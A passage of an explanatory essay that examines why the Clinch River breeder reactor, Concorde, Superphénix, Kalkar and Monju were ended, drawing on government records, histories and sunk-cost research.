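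### The cost-sharing plan

The Department of Energy sent Congress its plan for private money on 1 August 1983. Congress would provide $1.5 billion of the remaining $2.5 billion, and private sources would provide $1 billion. The private share consisted of a $675 million short-term loan, $150 million from investors who would become part-owners, and $175 million that the utilities had already promised. In 1990 the project would repay the loan, with interest, by selling $1.04 billion of bonds. The bonds would carry a loan guarantee, so the government would repay the lenders if the project could not. The government would also return investors' money if the reactor was never finished or licensed, make up any shortfall in its revenue, and compensate investors if Congress changed the tax rules.

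The Congressional Budget Office, which analyses spending for Congress, calculated that the part-owners would earn about 37 percent after tax and that the plan would cost the Treasury nearly $250 million more than paying for the reactor directly. Senator James McClure, who managed the plan in the Senate, denied that it guaranteed a 37 percent return. He said Congress had asked for a smaller charge on the federal budget, and had never asked investors to share the risk. The wording of the instruction supports him. But because investors would pay only if the government took the risk, their willingness to invest did not show that they expected the reactor to make money.

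The plan would also have ended the yearly vote, because Congress would have granted the full $1.5 billion at once. Gordon Humphrey, the New Hampshire Republican for whom Sokolski now worked, objected that Congress would be giving up its control over the project. McClure saw ending the yearly vote as an advantage, since he blamed the government's repeated changes of mind for hundreds of millions of dollars of the overrun. Both had a point, because the yearly vote had helped make the reactor more expensive and had also given opponents another chance to stop it each time they lost.

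On 26 October 1983 the Senate voted 56 to 40 to set the plan aside, according to the League of Conservation Voters' *Clinch River Nuclear Breeder Reactor* (1983). The House had already passed its version of the bill without money for the reactor, so the project was over. Sokolski writes that Baker, seeing he would lose, had asked Freeman to make customers of the Tennessee Valley Authority, the region's federal power company, pay for finishing the reactor. Freeman, who by then had the deciding vote on the authority's board, refused.

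### Why the votes changed

Cheaper uranium and slower growth in electricity use removed the original reason for building the reactor, but they don't explain why the project ended in 1983, because Carter had cited both six years earlier. McClure could also point out that Americans were using 20 percent more electricity than a decade before, even as they used less of other kinds of energy.

The alliance between conservatives and environmentalists was newer. Earlier opponents had mostly been Democrats with environmental concerns. Humphrey told his fellow conservatives that "you do not have to support everything radioactive to be conservative", and he could quote the *Wall Street Journal* as well as Heritage. The alliance gave opponents about as many votes as supporters, but it was already active in 1982, when it lost twice by a single vote.

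The cost-sharing plan best fits the timing of the defeat. It arrived after the last narrow win, and the Budget Office published its criticism of the plan only weeks before the final vote. Senators who had been waiting for industry to pay more now knew that it would not do so at its own risk. Sokolski says that 16 former supporters decided the outcome. But the opposition had grown by only eight votes since December, so some of the 16 had probably changed sides earlier. He also thinks one of his graphs hurt the project. It showed that the reactor had always been about seven years from completion, and for the first time the reactor's supporters published no reply. The official completion dates roughly match the graph, since they were always seven to nine years away.

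Clinch River ended because it was failing. Danger mattered more in the first serious call to stop it, in 1977, when Carter's main argument was the spread of nuclear weapons. But several people who met him in June 1978 told GAO that he no longer opposed the reactor for that reason. A White House official insisted it was still a basic concern, while Energy Department officials said in 1979 that it was no longer the main one. Environmental groups kept making the proliferation argument, but the conservatives who joined them talked mostly about money.

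Carter's fear of plutonium may still have mattered indirectly. Because he suspended licensing and site work, the reactor had no large construction workforce when the economic case collapsed. If building had begun in the late 1970s, senators in 1983 would have been voting on a partly built power station and its construction jobs. But the delay was expensive. GAO's *Present Status of the Clinch River Breeder Reactor Project* (1978) put total spending at $505 million in early 1978, so about $1.1 billion of the $1.6 billion was spent after that.

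Fear of an accident may also have changed a few votes. An unnamed former Senate aide told Sokolski that in 1982 the department filmed a test in which hot sodium touched concrete like that of the reactor's containment building, and the concrete exploded. Officials showed the film to aides of the project's supporters because lining the building with steel would require hundreds of millions of dollars more. The aide said that several senators changed their votes after hearing about it. This is one person's recollection, more than thirty years later, and he could not tell how much of the senators' alarm was about the explosion and how much was about the added cost.

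## A treaty with no way out: Concorde and the sunk-cost explanation

Congress ended Clinch River by leaving it out of a spending bill. British ministers couldn't do the same with Concorde, because Britain had signed a treaty to build it with France, and their lawyers warned that France could claim much of what Britain saved by pulling out. Two governments looked hard for a way out but kept paying. Concorde has become the standard example of people spending more on a failing project because they can't bear to waste what they have already spent. Most of the evidence from inside the British government favours other explanations for why Britain continued.

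### The agreement of 1962

Concorde was designed to carry about 100 passengers at twice the speed of sound. In 1959 a committee of British aircraft firms, airlines and ministries recommended building such an airliner. *Concorde* (Owen, 2002), which combines government papers with the recollections of ministers, officials and engineers at a 1998 seminar, shows that there were doubts about the project well before Britain committed itself. Selwyn Lloyd, who ran the Treasury, proposed abandoning it in June 1961, 17 months before that commitment. In November 1962 a committee of ministers told the Cabinet that the likely earnings could not justify the airliner. Development would cost £150 million to £170 million, and buyers would probably take "substantially less than 170" aircraft. The manufacturers expected the state to pay for all the development. The national airline, BOAC, would commit only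 if the government carried the risk.

Peter Baldwin, who worked in the Cabinet's secretariat, remembered the committee's chairman telling his colleagues that they would do it and would rue it. According to Baldwin, the prime minister, Harold Macmillan, settled the matter by saying that he would not let President de Gaulle do it alone. Macmillan's government was also trying to join the European Economic Community (EEC), and France could block its entry.

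The two governments signed the treaty on 29 November 1962. Its seven short articles divided the work, the spending and the income from sales equally, and set up a committee of officials to supervise. They included no limit on the cost, no date for a review and no way for either country to leave. The commitment had grown during the drafting. In July the draft covered only further studies, for which the Treasury would allow £50,000. By early November it covered designing an aircraft, and the final text added producing it.

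Ministers apparently left out a cancellation clause on purpose. Christopher Benjamin, who worked in the offices of three successive aviation ministers, once asked the first, Peter Thorneycroft, about it. Thorneycroft, who had done most of the negotiating, replied that you could not start something so big with the French on the assumption that you were going to stop. Eileen Denza, a Foreign Office lawyer, heard from colleagues that the aim was to keep the French from backing out. Aubrey Jones, who first suggested a joint aircraft to France in 1959, was tired of the Treasury cancelling projects and thought it would find a shared one harder to cancel. These are memories from more than thirty years later, and Benjamin found no written record of the decision, but all three suggest that people on the British side wanted the project to be hard to end.

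In Dewatripont and Maskin's model, adding a second lender makes a bad project easier to stop, because both lenders have to agree before it gets more money. The Concorde treaty made stopping harder, because neither government could safely stop unless the other agreed.

### How the cost grew

| Date | Development cost, both countries | Expected sales |
|---|---|---|
| 1959 | £75–95 million | 150–500 |
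| 1962 | £150–170 million | fewer than 170 |
| 1966 | about £500 million | 150 |
| 1967 | £550–600 million | 74 reserved by airlines |
| Outcome | about £1,100 million | 16 built |

The 1959 figures and the final cost come from Nick Gardner, who prepared the ministry's estimates. The 1966 cost is double the British share. The 74 reservations only held places in the delivery queue, and George Edwards, who ran the British Aircraft Corporation, called them phoney orders. Part of the increase in cost came from inflation and a devaluation of the pound, and part from repeated design changes.

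Gardner described how one such change led to the next. As the aircraft got heavier, it needed larger wheels, which did not fit inside the thin wing, so the engineers added a bulge. The bulge increased drag, so the aircraft needed more fuel, a stronger structure to carry it, and still larger wheels. Passengers and baggage made up only about 6 percent of the take-off weight, so there was very little room for error. The engineers had to redesign the whole aircraft at least twice.

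Better forecasts were possible. In 1967 Peter Champion, an analyst at the British Aircraft Corporation, wrote a paper that used the history of other aircraft to predict that Concorde's final weight would be 400,000 pounds. The actual figure was 405,000. By his own account, his cost estimates were also much closer than any others he knew of. The managing director told him to tear the paper up, but came to accept it over the following months.

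### Attempts to leave

A Labour government took office in October 1964 and within ten days announced that it would cut "prestige projects" and wanted to re-examine Concorde urgently. Three senior ministers had in effect made the decision without consulting Roy Jenkins, the aviation minister. He thought it foolish to announce it before talking to France and argued against it in Cabinet, but lost. The government's lawyers advised that if France went to the International Court in The Hague, Britain would lose and might owe about £200 million. Denza, who researched the precedents, explained that a country that withdrew unlawfully normally had to compensate the other side for its losses. If Britain withdrew, it would still pay half the bill for an aircraft that brought France all the credit.

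Jenkins also worried that political opponents would bring up the £200 million in every later argument about public spending, while nobody would notice the money saved. He was about to lose several military aircraft projects too. According to *When Missions Fail* (Kelsey, 2023), he warned the Cabinet that the British Aircraft Corporation could not survive the cancellation of both Concorde and its TSR-2 bomber. In January 1965 the government announced that it would stand by the treaty.

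It is unclear whether France would have sued. A British official who spoke to his French counterpart in 1964 was sure that French officials intended to. Jenkins later heard strong hints, which he couldn't verify, that France had made its last protest and would have accepted cancellation. Another official, M. J. Michell, gathered years afterwards that the French ministry's own lawyers had expected to lose. In 1966 Burke Trend, the Cabinet Secretary, wondered whether the French would be glad to stop if they could blame Britain. Each government may have been waiting for the other to leave first, because whichever did would face a claim.

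In January 1968 the Cabinet compared the costs. Leaving would save about £200 million, but Britain would owe its own manufacturers £50 million, and the court might award France as much as £200 million in damages. So leaving would save money only if Britain expected to pay less than £150 million in damages, and the Attorney-General said Britain had no legal grounds for withdrawing. He thought it might have grounds by 1969, if it was clear by then that the aircraft would not sell. Waiting would cost £100 million, plus the same £50 million to the manufacturers, which was still less than the £250 million Britain might have to pay for leaving at once.

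So the Cabinet waited, although some ministers had wanted to leave anyway because the savings would come within two years and the damages only after about three. Others replied that this amounted to a forced loan from the French. Ministers also predicted, correctly, that in 1969 someone would argue that more time and money could solve the remaining problems. In 1968 Tony Benn, the technology minister, got his French counterpart to agree to judge Concorde by its commercial prospects. But according to Sakade's *Trapped in a Loveless Marriage*, by the end of 1969 the two governments disagreed about what that agreement was.

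Edward Heath's Conservative government reconsidered the project in 1970. Its lawyers now put the possible damages at between £40 million and £230 million. Heath did not want to go to court or upset France while Britain was negotiating to join the EEC, so he postponed the decision until after more test flights and then postponed it again. In November 1971 Lord Rothschild, who headed a new policy unit serving the whole Cabinet, called Concorde "a commercial disaster" that should never have been started, but he still recommended continuing for political reasons.

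The airlines then limited how large the project could be. Pan American gave up its reservations in January 1973, and the rest of the market collapsed. By the end of that year even the manufacturers expected to sell only about 40 of the existing design. They asked for another £150 million to develop a quieter version with a longer range, and forecast at least 130 sales, which British officials did not believe. Early in 1974 a committee of British and French officials concluded that Concorde had virtually no market. Under the 1968 terms, this finding could have allowed the two countries to withdraw together.

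Labour returned to office in March 1974, and Benn, now the industry minister, published the figures. Ken Binning, the official in charge of Concorde, recalled that the French took this more calmly than London had expected. Benn represented Bristol, where British workers built the aircraft, and he fought for it against much of the Cabinet. France's new president, Valéry Giscard d'Estaing, wanted 19 aircraft, according to Sakade. In July he and Prime Minister Harold Wilson took 15 minutes, by Binning's account, to agree to finish the 16 that their governments had already authorised and to promise no more.

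No airline outside Britain and France bought a Concorde. BOAC ordered five and Air France four, and the governments later gave the two airlines five more that had not sold. In 1979 Britain let British Airways, BOAC's successor, write off what it had paid. Owen puts the two countries' public spending on Concorde at over £1,700 million, of which Britain paid about £880 million.

Sakade argues that continuing cost Britain more than the damages for withdrawing would have. The historians Johnman and Lynch, who studied the years up to 1964, concluded the opposite. Britain had spent only about £40 million by mid-1966 and went on to spend more than £800 million, while no estimate of the damages went above £230 million. However, inflation exaggerates the difference, and Denza pointed out that the likely damages rose with the cost of the aircraft. Sakade is probably right if France would have given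 up too, but Britain might have saved very little if France had finished Concorde alone and sued for Britain's half of the cost.

Production ended because Concorde was failing commercially. Its harm to people on the ground contributed to this by shrinking the market. The sonic boom kept it from flying at full speed over land, and its noise led to a long legal fight over landing in New York. The danger to passengers became an issue much later. In July 2000 a Concorde crashed near Paris, killing 113 people, after a burst tyre damaged a fuel tank. Burst tyres had damaged fuel tanks five times before, without causing a fire. Regulators suspended the aircraft's airworthiness certificates within weeks. The airlines later resumed flights and retired Concorde in 2003.

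### Henderson's "Two British Errors"

David Henderson had been chief economist at the Ministry of Aviation in the 1960s. His *Two British Errors* (1977) compared the costs and benefits to the country of Concorde and the advanced gas-cooled reactor, a British design for nuclear power stations. He called them "two of the three worst civil investment decisions in the history of mankind". According to Kelsey, he estimated that the two had lost £4.4 billion in 1975 prices, or about £33 billion in 2023 prices. That was at least 12 times what all British universities then spent on research and development in a year.

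Henderson thought ministers had heard too much from engineers employed by the state, who wanted the projects to go ahead. He also blamed the civil service's sense of decorum. Officials did not comment on another department's business, and because advice was anonymous, nobody had to answer for bad advice.

Kelsey checked this account against the government's files and found it partly right. The two senior officials on Concorde in the late 1960s were aeronautical engineers from the research establishment that had first promoted the airliner, and they defended it after colleagues wanted to stop the project. But they were never the only advisers. The Treasury had expected from the beginning that the cost would rise and sales would disappoint.

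By 1970 officials at the sponsoring ministry were telling their minister, Geoffrey Rippon, that Concorde was "not an economic project" and that cancelling it would save about £150 million. Rippon told the Cabinet it was too early to judge. Officials at the Board of Trade asked their minister to argue for cancellation, but he submitted a paper that avoided the subject. Foreign Office officials doubted that withdrawing would do much harm to the EEC negotiations, but Rippon's paper still stressed the need to keep France's support. Henderson was right that the Cabinet did not get the full picture, but in 1970 ministers rather than engineers kept it from them.

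Henderson also believed that Whitehall had learned nothing. Kelsey disagrees because he sees the cut in production as a disguised cancellation. Planners in the mid-1960s had assumed a run of 150 aircraft, but the government eventually paid for its share of only 16.

### The experiments behind the "Concorde fallacy"

The phrase "Concorde fallacy" comes from biology. Robert Trivers had suggested in 1972 that mothers desert their young less often than fathers because they have already invested more in them. Dawkins and Carlisle replied in 1976 that a parent does better to favour an older offspring because it needs less care from now on, regardless of how much the parent has already invested. Later experiments supported them. *Are Sunk Costs Fallacies?*, a review by the pseudonymous essayist Gwern, describes one from 1991 in which mice with eight pups defended them against an intruder more fiercely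 than mice with four. Mice whose litters had been reduced from eight to four a few hours earlier fought no harder than those that had only ever had four.

People do seem to be influenced by sunk costs, at least in questionnaires. In *The Psychology of Sunk Cost* (1985), Arkes and Blumer asked people to imagine running an airline that had spent $10 million developing a plane invisible to radar. When the project was 90 percent complete, a rival began selling a plane that was also invisible to radar, but faster and cheaper to run. About 85 percent of people said the airline should spend the last 10 percent to finish its own plane. Arkes and Blumer asked a second group whether to spend $1 million on developing the same inferior plane, without mentioning any earlier spending, and only 17 percent said yes. Students who had just learned about sunk costs in an economics course did no better than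 other students.

Arkes and Blumer also ran an experiment with real money. They gave some buyers of theatre season tickets a discount of $2 or $7 and charged others the full price. Over the first five plays, people who had paid full price used an average of 4.11 tickets, compared with 3.32 and 3.29 for the two discount groups. Over the last five plays, the groups did not differ reliably. The sample was only 54 people. Friedman and colleagues later criticised Arkes and Blumer for not explaining why they split the season in half and for not reporting a test for the whole season. Friedman's team also knew of no attempt to repeat the experiment.

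Barry Staw's *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (1976) tested escalation of commitment. Business students played a company executive. Some chose which of two divisions would receive research money, while others learned that a predecessor had already chosen. All of them then saw how the funded division had performed and divided another $20 million between the two. Students whose own choice had turned out badly gave the same division about $13 million on average. The other groups gave it between $8 million and $9.5 million. Arkes and Blumer, however, found only moderate support for the idea that personal involvement strengthens the sunk-cost effect.

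Later studies confirm the effect but differ on its cause and importance. Wang and Keil (2005) combined 20 experiments and found a large effect on average, though its size varied widely between experiments. Several studies found that being close to finishing influenced people more than the amount already spent, which makes the radar question hard to interpret because it mentions both. The effect often shrinks when people can learn from repeated decisions. In two field studies in Africa, households that had paid for mosquito nets used them no more than households that got them free.

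### Does the fallacy explain Concorde?

Gwern argues that organisations continue failing projects mostly for reasons other than psychology. A project that loses the country money may still pay the wages of the people who decide whether to continue it, or win them votes. This fits the politics of 1974. Concorde's British test pilot recalled that at a mass meeting of aircraft workers, someone handed Benn a note reminding him that his job depended on them. But Gwern's own evidence on Concorde is thin and comes from Wikipedia, so the government papers are a better test.

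They show ministers continuing to spend because they feared damages, a quarrel with France and the decline of the aircraft industry. These were all future consequences, so weighing them was not a reasoning error, even if ministers overestimated some of them. In September 1970 Trend told the Cabinet that, even leaving aside everything already spent, further spending would lose money on the most favourable assumptions. Heath's ministers therefore continued after Trend had explicitly excluded the sunk cost. Officials do sometimes commit the sunk-cost fallacy in writing, as GAO did when it argued for finishing Clinch River.

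Escalation of commitment explains the behaviour of some individual ministers better than that of the governments. Rippon had been a junior aviation minister when Concorde began, and Benn had been responsible for it in the late 1960s. Both later defended it, though Benn also had voters to consider. But Labour had no part in the 1962 decision and still could not withdraw in 1964, when its ministers had good reason to blame their predecessors.

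Sunk costs may have had more influence on the forecasts. Arkes and Blumer found that people who had put money into a project rated its chances of success higher than people who had not. Handel Davies, who worked on Concorde for decades, admitted that he and other engineers may have let enthusiasm for their technical achievement cloud their judgement. Michell remembered a constant feeling in the ministry that everything would be fine once the project got over the next hump. Neither man said that past spending caused this optimism, and engineers can be too hopeful about a project before any money has been spent.

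Much less evidence is available about why France continued. Henri Perrier, a French flight-test engineer, said that over 90 percent of the French public opposed cancellation in 1974, including the Communists, who could not easily criticize Concorde as a luxury for the rich because the Soviet Union was building its own supersonic airliner. The British papers record what French ministers told the British government, and those ministers had good reason to sound determined whatever they thought of the aircraft.

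## National energy plans: the breeders at Creys-Malville, Kalkar and Monju

France, West Germany and Japan each built a large fast breeder reactor as part of a national energy plan because they expected uranium to become scarce and wanted to import less fuel. None of the reactors faced yearly votes like those on Clinch River. But each needed an operating licence, and licensing disputes contributed at least as much as shortages of money to ending the projects.

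| | Superphénix, France | SNR-300, West Germany | Monju, Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electrical output | 1,200 MW | 300 MW | 280 MW |
| First chain reaction | 1985 | never | 1994 |
| First serious official or internal objection | 1982, engineer's report | 1985, state government | 2011, spending review |
| Decision to close | June 1997 | March 1991 | December 2016 |
| Cost | about 65 billion francs, with clean-up | about 7 billion marks | over 1 trillion yen, before clean-up |
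| Immediate trigger | change of government | no operating licence | no acceptable operator |

### Superphénix

President Valéry Giscard d'Estaing and a small energy council decided in April 1976 to build Superphénix at Creys-Malville, on the Rhône east of Lyon. The price of uranium had risen from $6 to $40 a pound in three years. Giscard said breeders would turn France's own uranium into an energy reserve comparable to Saudi Arabia's. André Giraud, who headed the French Atomic Energy Commission (CEA), predicted 540 commercial breeders worldwide by 2000. The government announced its decision a year later, after work on the site had begun. In July 1977 about 50,000 people demonstrated nearby, and a police grenade killed a local teacher, Vital Michalon. Three days later the industry minister said construction would continue.

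The planners had some reason for confidence. *The Story of the European Fast Reactor Cooperation* (Marth 1993) reports that France's previous breeder, the 250-megawatt Phénix, exceeded its cost estimate by less than 10 percent and ran at almost 60 percent of capacity for its first ten years. But Superphénix was nearly five times as powerful, a much bigger jump than the gradual steps that engineers recommended to GAO during the Clinch River dispute.

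A company owned by French and Italian utilities and a German-led consortium built the reactor at Creys-Malville. The state-owned French utility, EDF, held 51 percent and eventually paid 38 billion of the total 65 billion francs. Because the utilities carried so much of the cost, parliament had no yearly grant it could refuse. In 1982 Jean-Louis Fensch, an engineer at France's atomic energy commission (CEA), told an official advisory council on nuclear safety that breeders were the most complicated, polluting and inefficient way yet invented to save nuclear fuel. Construction continued, and by the time the reactor was ready, its cost had risen by 80 percent. Each kilowatt of capacity cost more than twice as much as in a water-cooled station, and the price of uranium, the fuel that breeders were meant to save, had fallen to $15 a pound.

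Superphénix began supplying electricity in January 1986. In March 1987 sodium started leaking, at about 20 litres an hour, from the drum that held fuel on its way in and out of the reactor. Engineers could not repair the drum, so they spent ten months devising another way to move the fuel, and getting it approved took 13 more. Cochran and colleagues add that the engineering firm responsible had laid off more than half its staff before the leak. The specialist who managed the drum's database had left, so it took some time to get into the records.

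Superphénix ran again from 1989 to July 1990, with interruptions. Then its operators found that a faulty compressor had been letting in air, which had reacted with the sodium to form an estimated 300 to 350 kilograms of sodium oxide. While they were cleaning the sodium, heavy snow brought down half the roof of the turbine hall. Over eleven years the reactor produced 8.2 terawatt-hours of electricity, less than 7 percent of what it could have produced at full power.

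### From power station to research reactor

Under French law, a reactor that stood idle for two years lost its operating permit, and Superphénix would reach that limit on 3 July 1992. French and Swiss opponents had already challenged its permit in the Conseil d'État, the highest administrative court, which annulled it in May 1991. In June 1992 the safety authority listed weaknesses that included poor protection against sodium fires, and proposed letting the reactor run for only a few months at 30 percent power. A few days before the deadline, Prime Minister Pierre Bérégovoy ordered better fire protection and a public inquiry before any restart. He also asked the research minister, Hubert Curien, whether the reactor could help destroy nuclear waste.

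Fast neutrons can split plutonium and other long-lived heavy elements in spent fuel, a process called transmutation. Without the uranium blanket around its core, a breeder can burn more plutonium than it makes. France had started its breeder program because it expected to need more plutonium, but by the 1990s it had far too much, and the same reactor could now reduce the surplus. In 1997 French reprocessing plants separated about 17 tonnes of plutonium, roughly as much as French breeders had used in their entire history.

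Curien reported that the idea was workable, and the inquiry was broadly favourable. In July 1994 the government issued a new permit, which made research and demonstration the reactor's main purpose instead of electricity. This made Superphénix much harder to call a failure. Its output and cost were easy to compare with those of other power stations, and it had done very badly on both, but now it only had to produce useful research results, and it was too early to judge whether it had.

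The new permit kept Superphénix going for about two and a half years, but the reactor did little of the promised research in that time. It ran for seven months, stopped because of an argon leak, and restarted in September 1995. In 1996, by far its best year, it generated almost half of its lifetime electricity. Its operators shut it down that Christmas to rearrange the core and start the transmutation program, and it never ran again. In February 1997 the Conseil d'État annulled the 1994 permit as well, because the public inquiry had considered a power station and the government had then licensed a research reactor.

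The Socialists and their allies won the parliamentary election that spring. Closing Superphénix was the first item in the Green Party's program, and the Greens' Dominique Voynet became environment minister. On 19 June the new prime minister, Lionel Jospin, told parliament that France would abandon the reactor. Some of EDF's senior managers had long thought the reactor a costly mistake, so the utility resisted less than it might have.

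Closing Superphénix was probably also the right financial decision. France's Court of Auditors put the running costs at 1.7 billion francs a year, and Cochran and colleagues valued the 3.65 terawatt-hours from the last two years at about 1 billion francs. At that price, the reactor had to produce about 6.2 terawatt-hours a year, or 59 percent of its capacity, to cover its running costs. Phénix had once reached that percentage, but Superphénix never came close. The dismantling costs, which the auditors later put at about €2 billion including waste management, had to be paid whenever the reactor closed. Superphénix closed because it was failing, and the timing depended on the election of a party that also considered it dangerous. Disputes over its safety had already contributed to the failure by keeping the reactor idle while officials and courts argued.

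Transmutation has remained an argument for building fast reactors since Superphénix closed. The US government proposed a program of "burner" reactors in 2006, although a National Academy of Sciences assessment had concluded in 1996 that the costs would be very high and the benefits marginal. The assessment found that cutting the world's stock of the elements to be transmuted by 99 percent would take hundreds of years. The Obama administration dropped the program in 2009.

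### Kalkar

The SNR-300, at Kalkar on the lower Rhine, was finished in 1985 but never started up. German, Belgian and Dutch utilities, led by Germany's RWE, had ordered it in 1972, and the German federal government paid for most of it. German states issue nuclear licences on the federal government's behalf, so the government of North Rhine-Westphalia could delay the reactor, even though others were paying for it and the state had to follow federal instructions.

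Willy Marth, who later managed research for the European breeder partners, has told the story of Kalkar in detail and blames the state. From 1976 its licensing officials required the designers to show that the plant could withstand a core that melted and blew itself apart. Construction slowed while engineers did the calculations. A constitutional case about whether German law allowed breeders took another year. Then the federal parliament set up a committee of inquiry, and the project hardly moved for nearly four years. A new federal coalition revived the project in 1982. At the peak, 3,300 people worked on the site, and by May 1985 the reactor was complete and needed only permission to load its fuel.

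By then the state government had turned against it. North Rhine-Westphalia mined coal, and its Social Democratic government preferred burning it to building nuclear power stations. After the party won an absolute majority in 1985, its leaders in the state opposed starting the reactor. The Chernobyl accident in April 1986 hardened their position, and that August the national party resolved to give up nuclear power within ten years. Opponents pointed out that the graphite at Chernobyl and the sodium at Kalkar could both burn, and that in some conditions the chain reaction in either reactor could speed itself up. The federal safety committee rejected the comparison in 1987. So did a group of experts from France, Britain, Japan and the United States, who found that even an exploding core would not destroy the reactor's primary system. The state still refused the permit.

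In 1988 the federal environment minister, Klaus Töpfer, ordered the state to resume licensing and to stop commissioning comparisons with Chernobyl. The state sued and in May 1990 lost on every point. A week later it announced a study of emergency planning and evacuation, which federal atomic law did not cover and Töpfer therefore could not control. The state had no authority to reject the reactor permanently, but it could keep starting new studies.

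Meanwhile, keeping the 500 remaining staff cost money, and the utilities had less and less reason to pay it. They had wanted the SNR-300 as a prototype for a much larger German breeder. But the European utilities admitted to one another at a meeting in Essen in June 1987 that they could build neither that reactor nor a second Superphénix, and they agreed to design one reactor together instead. Even with a permit, RWE would have had a small, expensive power station and no larger German breeder to follow it. On 20 March 1991 the manufacturer, the utilities and the federal research minister agreed to end the project. A Dutch businessman later bought the site and turned it into an amusement park.

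Of the three reactors, the SNR-300 comes closest to being one that a government stopped because it was dangerous. Marth regards the state's safety objections as political, and the experts who rejected them and the state's interest in coal support his view. But how much risk to accept is also a political question, and after Chernobyl many German voters wanted to accept less. Each year of delay added to the remaining cost and brought the first electricity no closer, so the funders eventually gave up without the state having to persuade them.

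The European Fast Reactor, the joint design that the utilities chose in Essen, ended almost unnoticed. Britain stopped paying for the research in March 1993, Germany also withdrew, and the utilities had promised nothing beyond that year. Hundreds of engineers worked on the project, but it had no site, so no town was expecting construction jobs.

### Monju

Monju, on the coast of Fukui prefecture, achieved its first chain reaction in April 1994 and began supplying electricity in August 1995. On 8 December that year, the flow of sodium through a pipe shook the metal sheath of a thermometer until it broke. Several hundred kilograms of sodium leaked out and caught fire. Nobody was hurt, and no radiation escaped because the sodium came from a secondary circuit that never touches the core. But the reactor's state-owned operator cut the worst damage out of the video it released and misled officials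 about when its staff had first entered the room. The concealment became public within weeks and damaged trust in the program more than the fire had.

Monju then stood idle for more than fourteen years. In 2003 a high court ruled that the government had never properly licensed it, but the Supreme Court overturned the ruling in 2005. The reactor restarted in May 2010. That August a 3.3-tonne fuel-handling machine fell into the reactor vessel, and Monju never ran again.

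In November 2011, eight months after the Fukushima nuclear disaster, a government spending review called for a fundamental rethink, including whether to keep Monju. Japan also created an independent regulator, the Nuclear Regulation Authority, which found that Monju's operator, by then called the Japan Atomic Energy Agency, had failed to inspect nearly 10,000 components on time. In 2013 the regulator banned preparations for a restart. In November 2015 it told the science minister that the agency was not fit to run Monju and recommended that he find another operator within about six months or reconsider the whole project. No suitable operator came forward.

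The government decided to close Monju on 21 December 2016. The reactor had run for about 250 days in 22 years. Officials estimated that restarting it would take eight years and at least 540 billion yen, while dismantling it would cost 375 billion yen over 30 years. Monju had been failing since 1995, but nobody ended it until the regulator had judged its safety, and the regulator's concern was mainly with the operator. Japan, too, had tried changing its reactor's purpose, and its 2014 energy plan described Monju as an international centre for research on reducing nuclear waste. This did not help, because a research reactor also needs an operator that the regulator trusts.

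Closing Monju threatened wider commitments on plutonium and spent fuel. Japan had about 48 tonnes of separated plutonium, most of it stored in Britain and France, and had promised other countries that it would not hold any without a use for it. The breeder program was supposed to provide that use, and was also the ultimate reason for reprocessing spent fuel, as Cochran and colleagues noted in 2010. Japan's power companies were sending spent fuel to a reprocessing plant under construction at Rokkasho, in Aomori prefecture. Aomori had accepted the fuel on a written promise that the plant's owner would take it away if reprocessing did not go ahead. The fuel would then have gone back to power stations whose storage pools were already filling up, and some of those stations might eventually have had to shut down.

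Fukui prefecture had hosted Monju for decades in return for jobs and public money, and its governor objected to the closure. The national government promised to build a new research reactor on the site and declared that it would continue with reprocessing and fast reactors. Japan could therefore close Monju without admitting that it no longer had a use for its plutonium, but it had to keep paying for the rest of the policy.

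### What the breeders cost, and the case for them

The usual figure for government spending on breeders is more than $50 billion. It comes from *History and status of fast breeder reactor programs worldwide* (2010), a press release for the study by Cochran and colleagues, issued by the International Panel on Fissile Materials, a group of arms-control experts from 17 countries. The press release includes Russia and India among the countries that spent this money, but the study's figure covers only a group of industrialised countries that excludes them.

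The study's figure includes research on ordinary reactors, which makes it too high, but it also understates French spending. France reported only $1 billion, although Superphénix alone cost about $14 billion in 2007 dollars. Elsewhere, the study puts French spending on breeders from 1960 to 1986 at $17.4 billion and Soviet and Russian spending at $12 billion. Together, those two programs cost nearly $30 billion, and that leaves out the United States, Japan, Germany, Britain and India. The world total could well exceed $50 billion, but nobody has confirmed this by adding up what each country spent on breeders.

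Supporters argue that this money bought a way to use nearly all the world's uranium. Ravi Grover, a member of India's Atomic Energy Commission, says India's ordinary reactors use about 0.8 percent of the energy in their fuel, according to NDTV's *India Enters New Nuclear Era As Kalpakkam Reactor Attains Criticality* (2026). A fast reactor uses about 10 percent in one pass and could reach 50 percent if operators recycled the fuel five times. His colleague Anil Kakodkar expects 80 to 100 times more energy from the same uranium, as Khaleej Times' *India hits nuclear breakthrough with successful test of prototype fast breeder reactor* (2026) reports. Supporters also say that the early reactors were prototypes and that later designs could avoid their faults. The designers of the European Fast Reactor calculated that its main parts would need about half as much steel as Superphénix's, and the utilities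 thought a series of such reactors could compete with advanced water-cooled ones.

Critics accept that breeders save uranium but argue that uranium is too cheap for this to matter much. Cochran and colleagues calculated that at $130 a kilogram, uranium made up only 0.3 cents of the cost of a kilowatt-hour, about 5 percent of the total for a new water-cooled reactor. A breeder that cost 25 percent more to build would add about 1.3 cents per kilowatt-hour. They cite another estimate that assumed breeders would cost only 5 percent more, and even then uranium had to reach $340 a kilogram before breeders became economical. From 1970 to 2009, uranium mostly cost less than $50 a kilogram. This argument is strong for a company that sells electricity but weaker for a government that fears losing access to foreign uranium and is willing to pay to protect itself.

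### Fast reactors in 2026

Thomas Cochran said in 2010 that fast-reactor programs had failed in seven countries, including Russia, and that India's showed no signs of success. He discounted the BN-600, Russia's working reactor, partly because it had never run on plutonium. But Russia's larger BN-800 entered commercial service in 2016 and by 2022 was running entirely on fuel made with plutonium.

Russia is also preparing a still larger sodium-cooled reactor, the BN-1200. Workers have been clearing the site, and construction should start in 2027, according to World Nuclear News' *BN-1200 targeted for construction start in 2027* (2026). At Seversk in Siberia, Russia is building the BREST-OD-300, which avoids sodium fires by using molten lead as its coolant. World Nuclear News' *Key equipment installed in BREST-OD-300 turbine hall* (2026) reports that builders were installing equipment there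 in October 2026. The complex around the reactor will reprocess its fuel on site, and President Putin has promised that it will start in 2030, according to the state news agency РИА Новости's *На стройке атомного "блока будущего" завершили важный этап* (2026).

India's 500-megawatt prototype at Kalpakkam achieved its first chain reaction on 6 April 2026. Its builders had expected this in 2010. In September the operator said it was still commissioning the reactor and expected to finish by March 2027, according to Aaj Tak's *भारत का न्यूक्लियर विस्तार प्लान*. Superphénix's serious troubles came after it had reached this stage, but the Indian reactor's supporters already call it a success. India has kept the reactor outside international inspection. Cochran and colleagues estimated that it could make enough weapon-grade plutonium for 20 to 30 bombs a year, so the Indian government may value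 it for its plutonium as well as its electricity.

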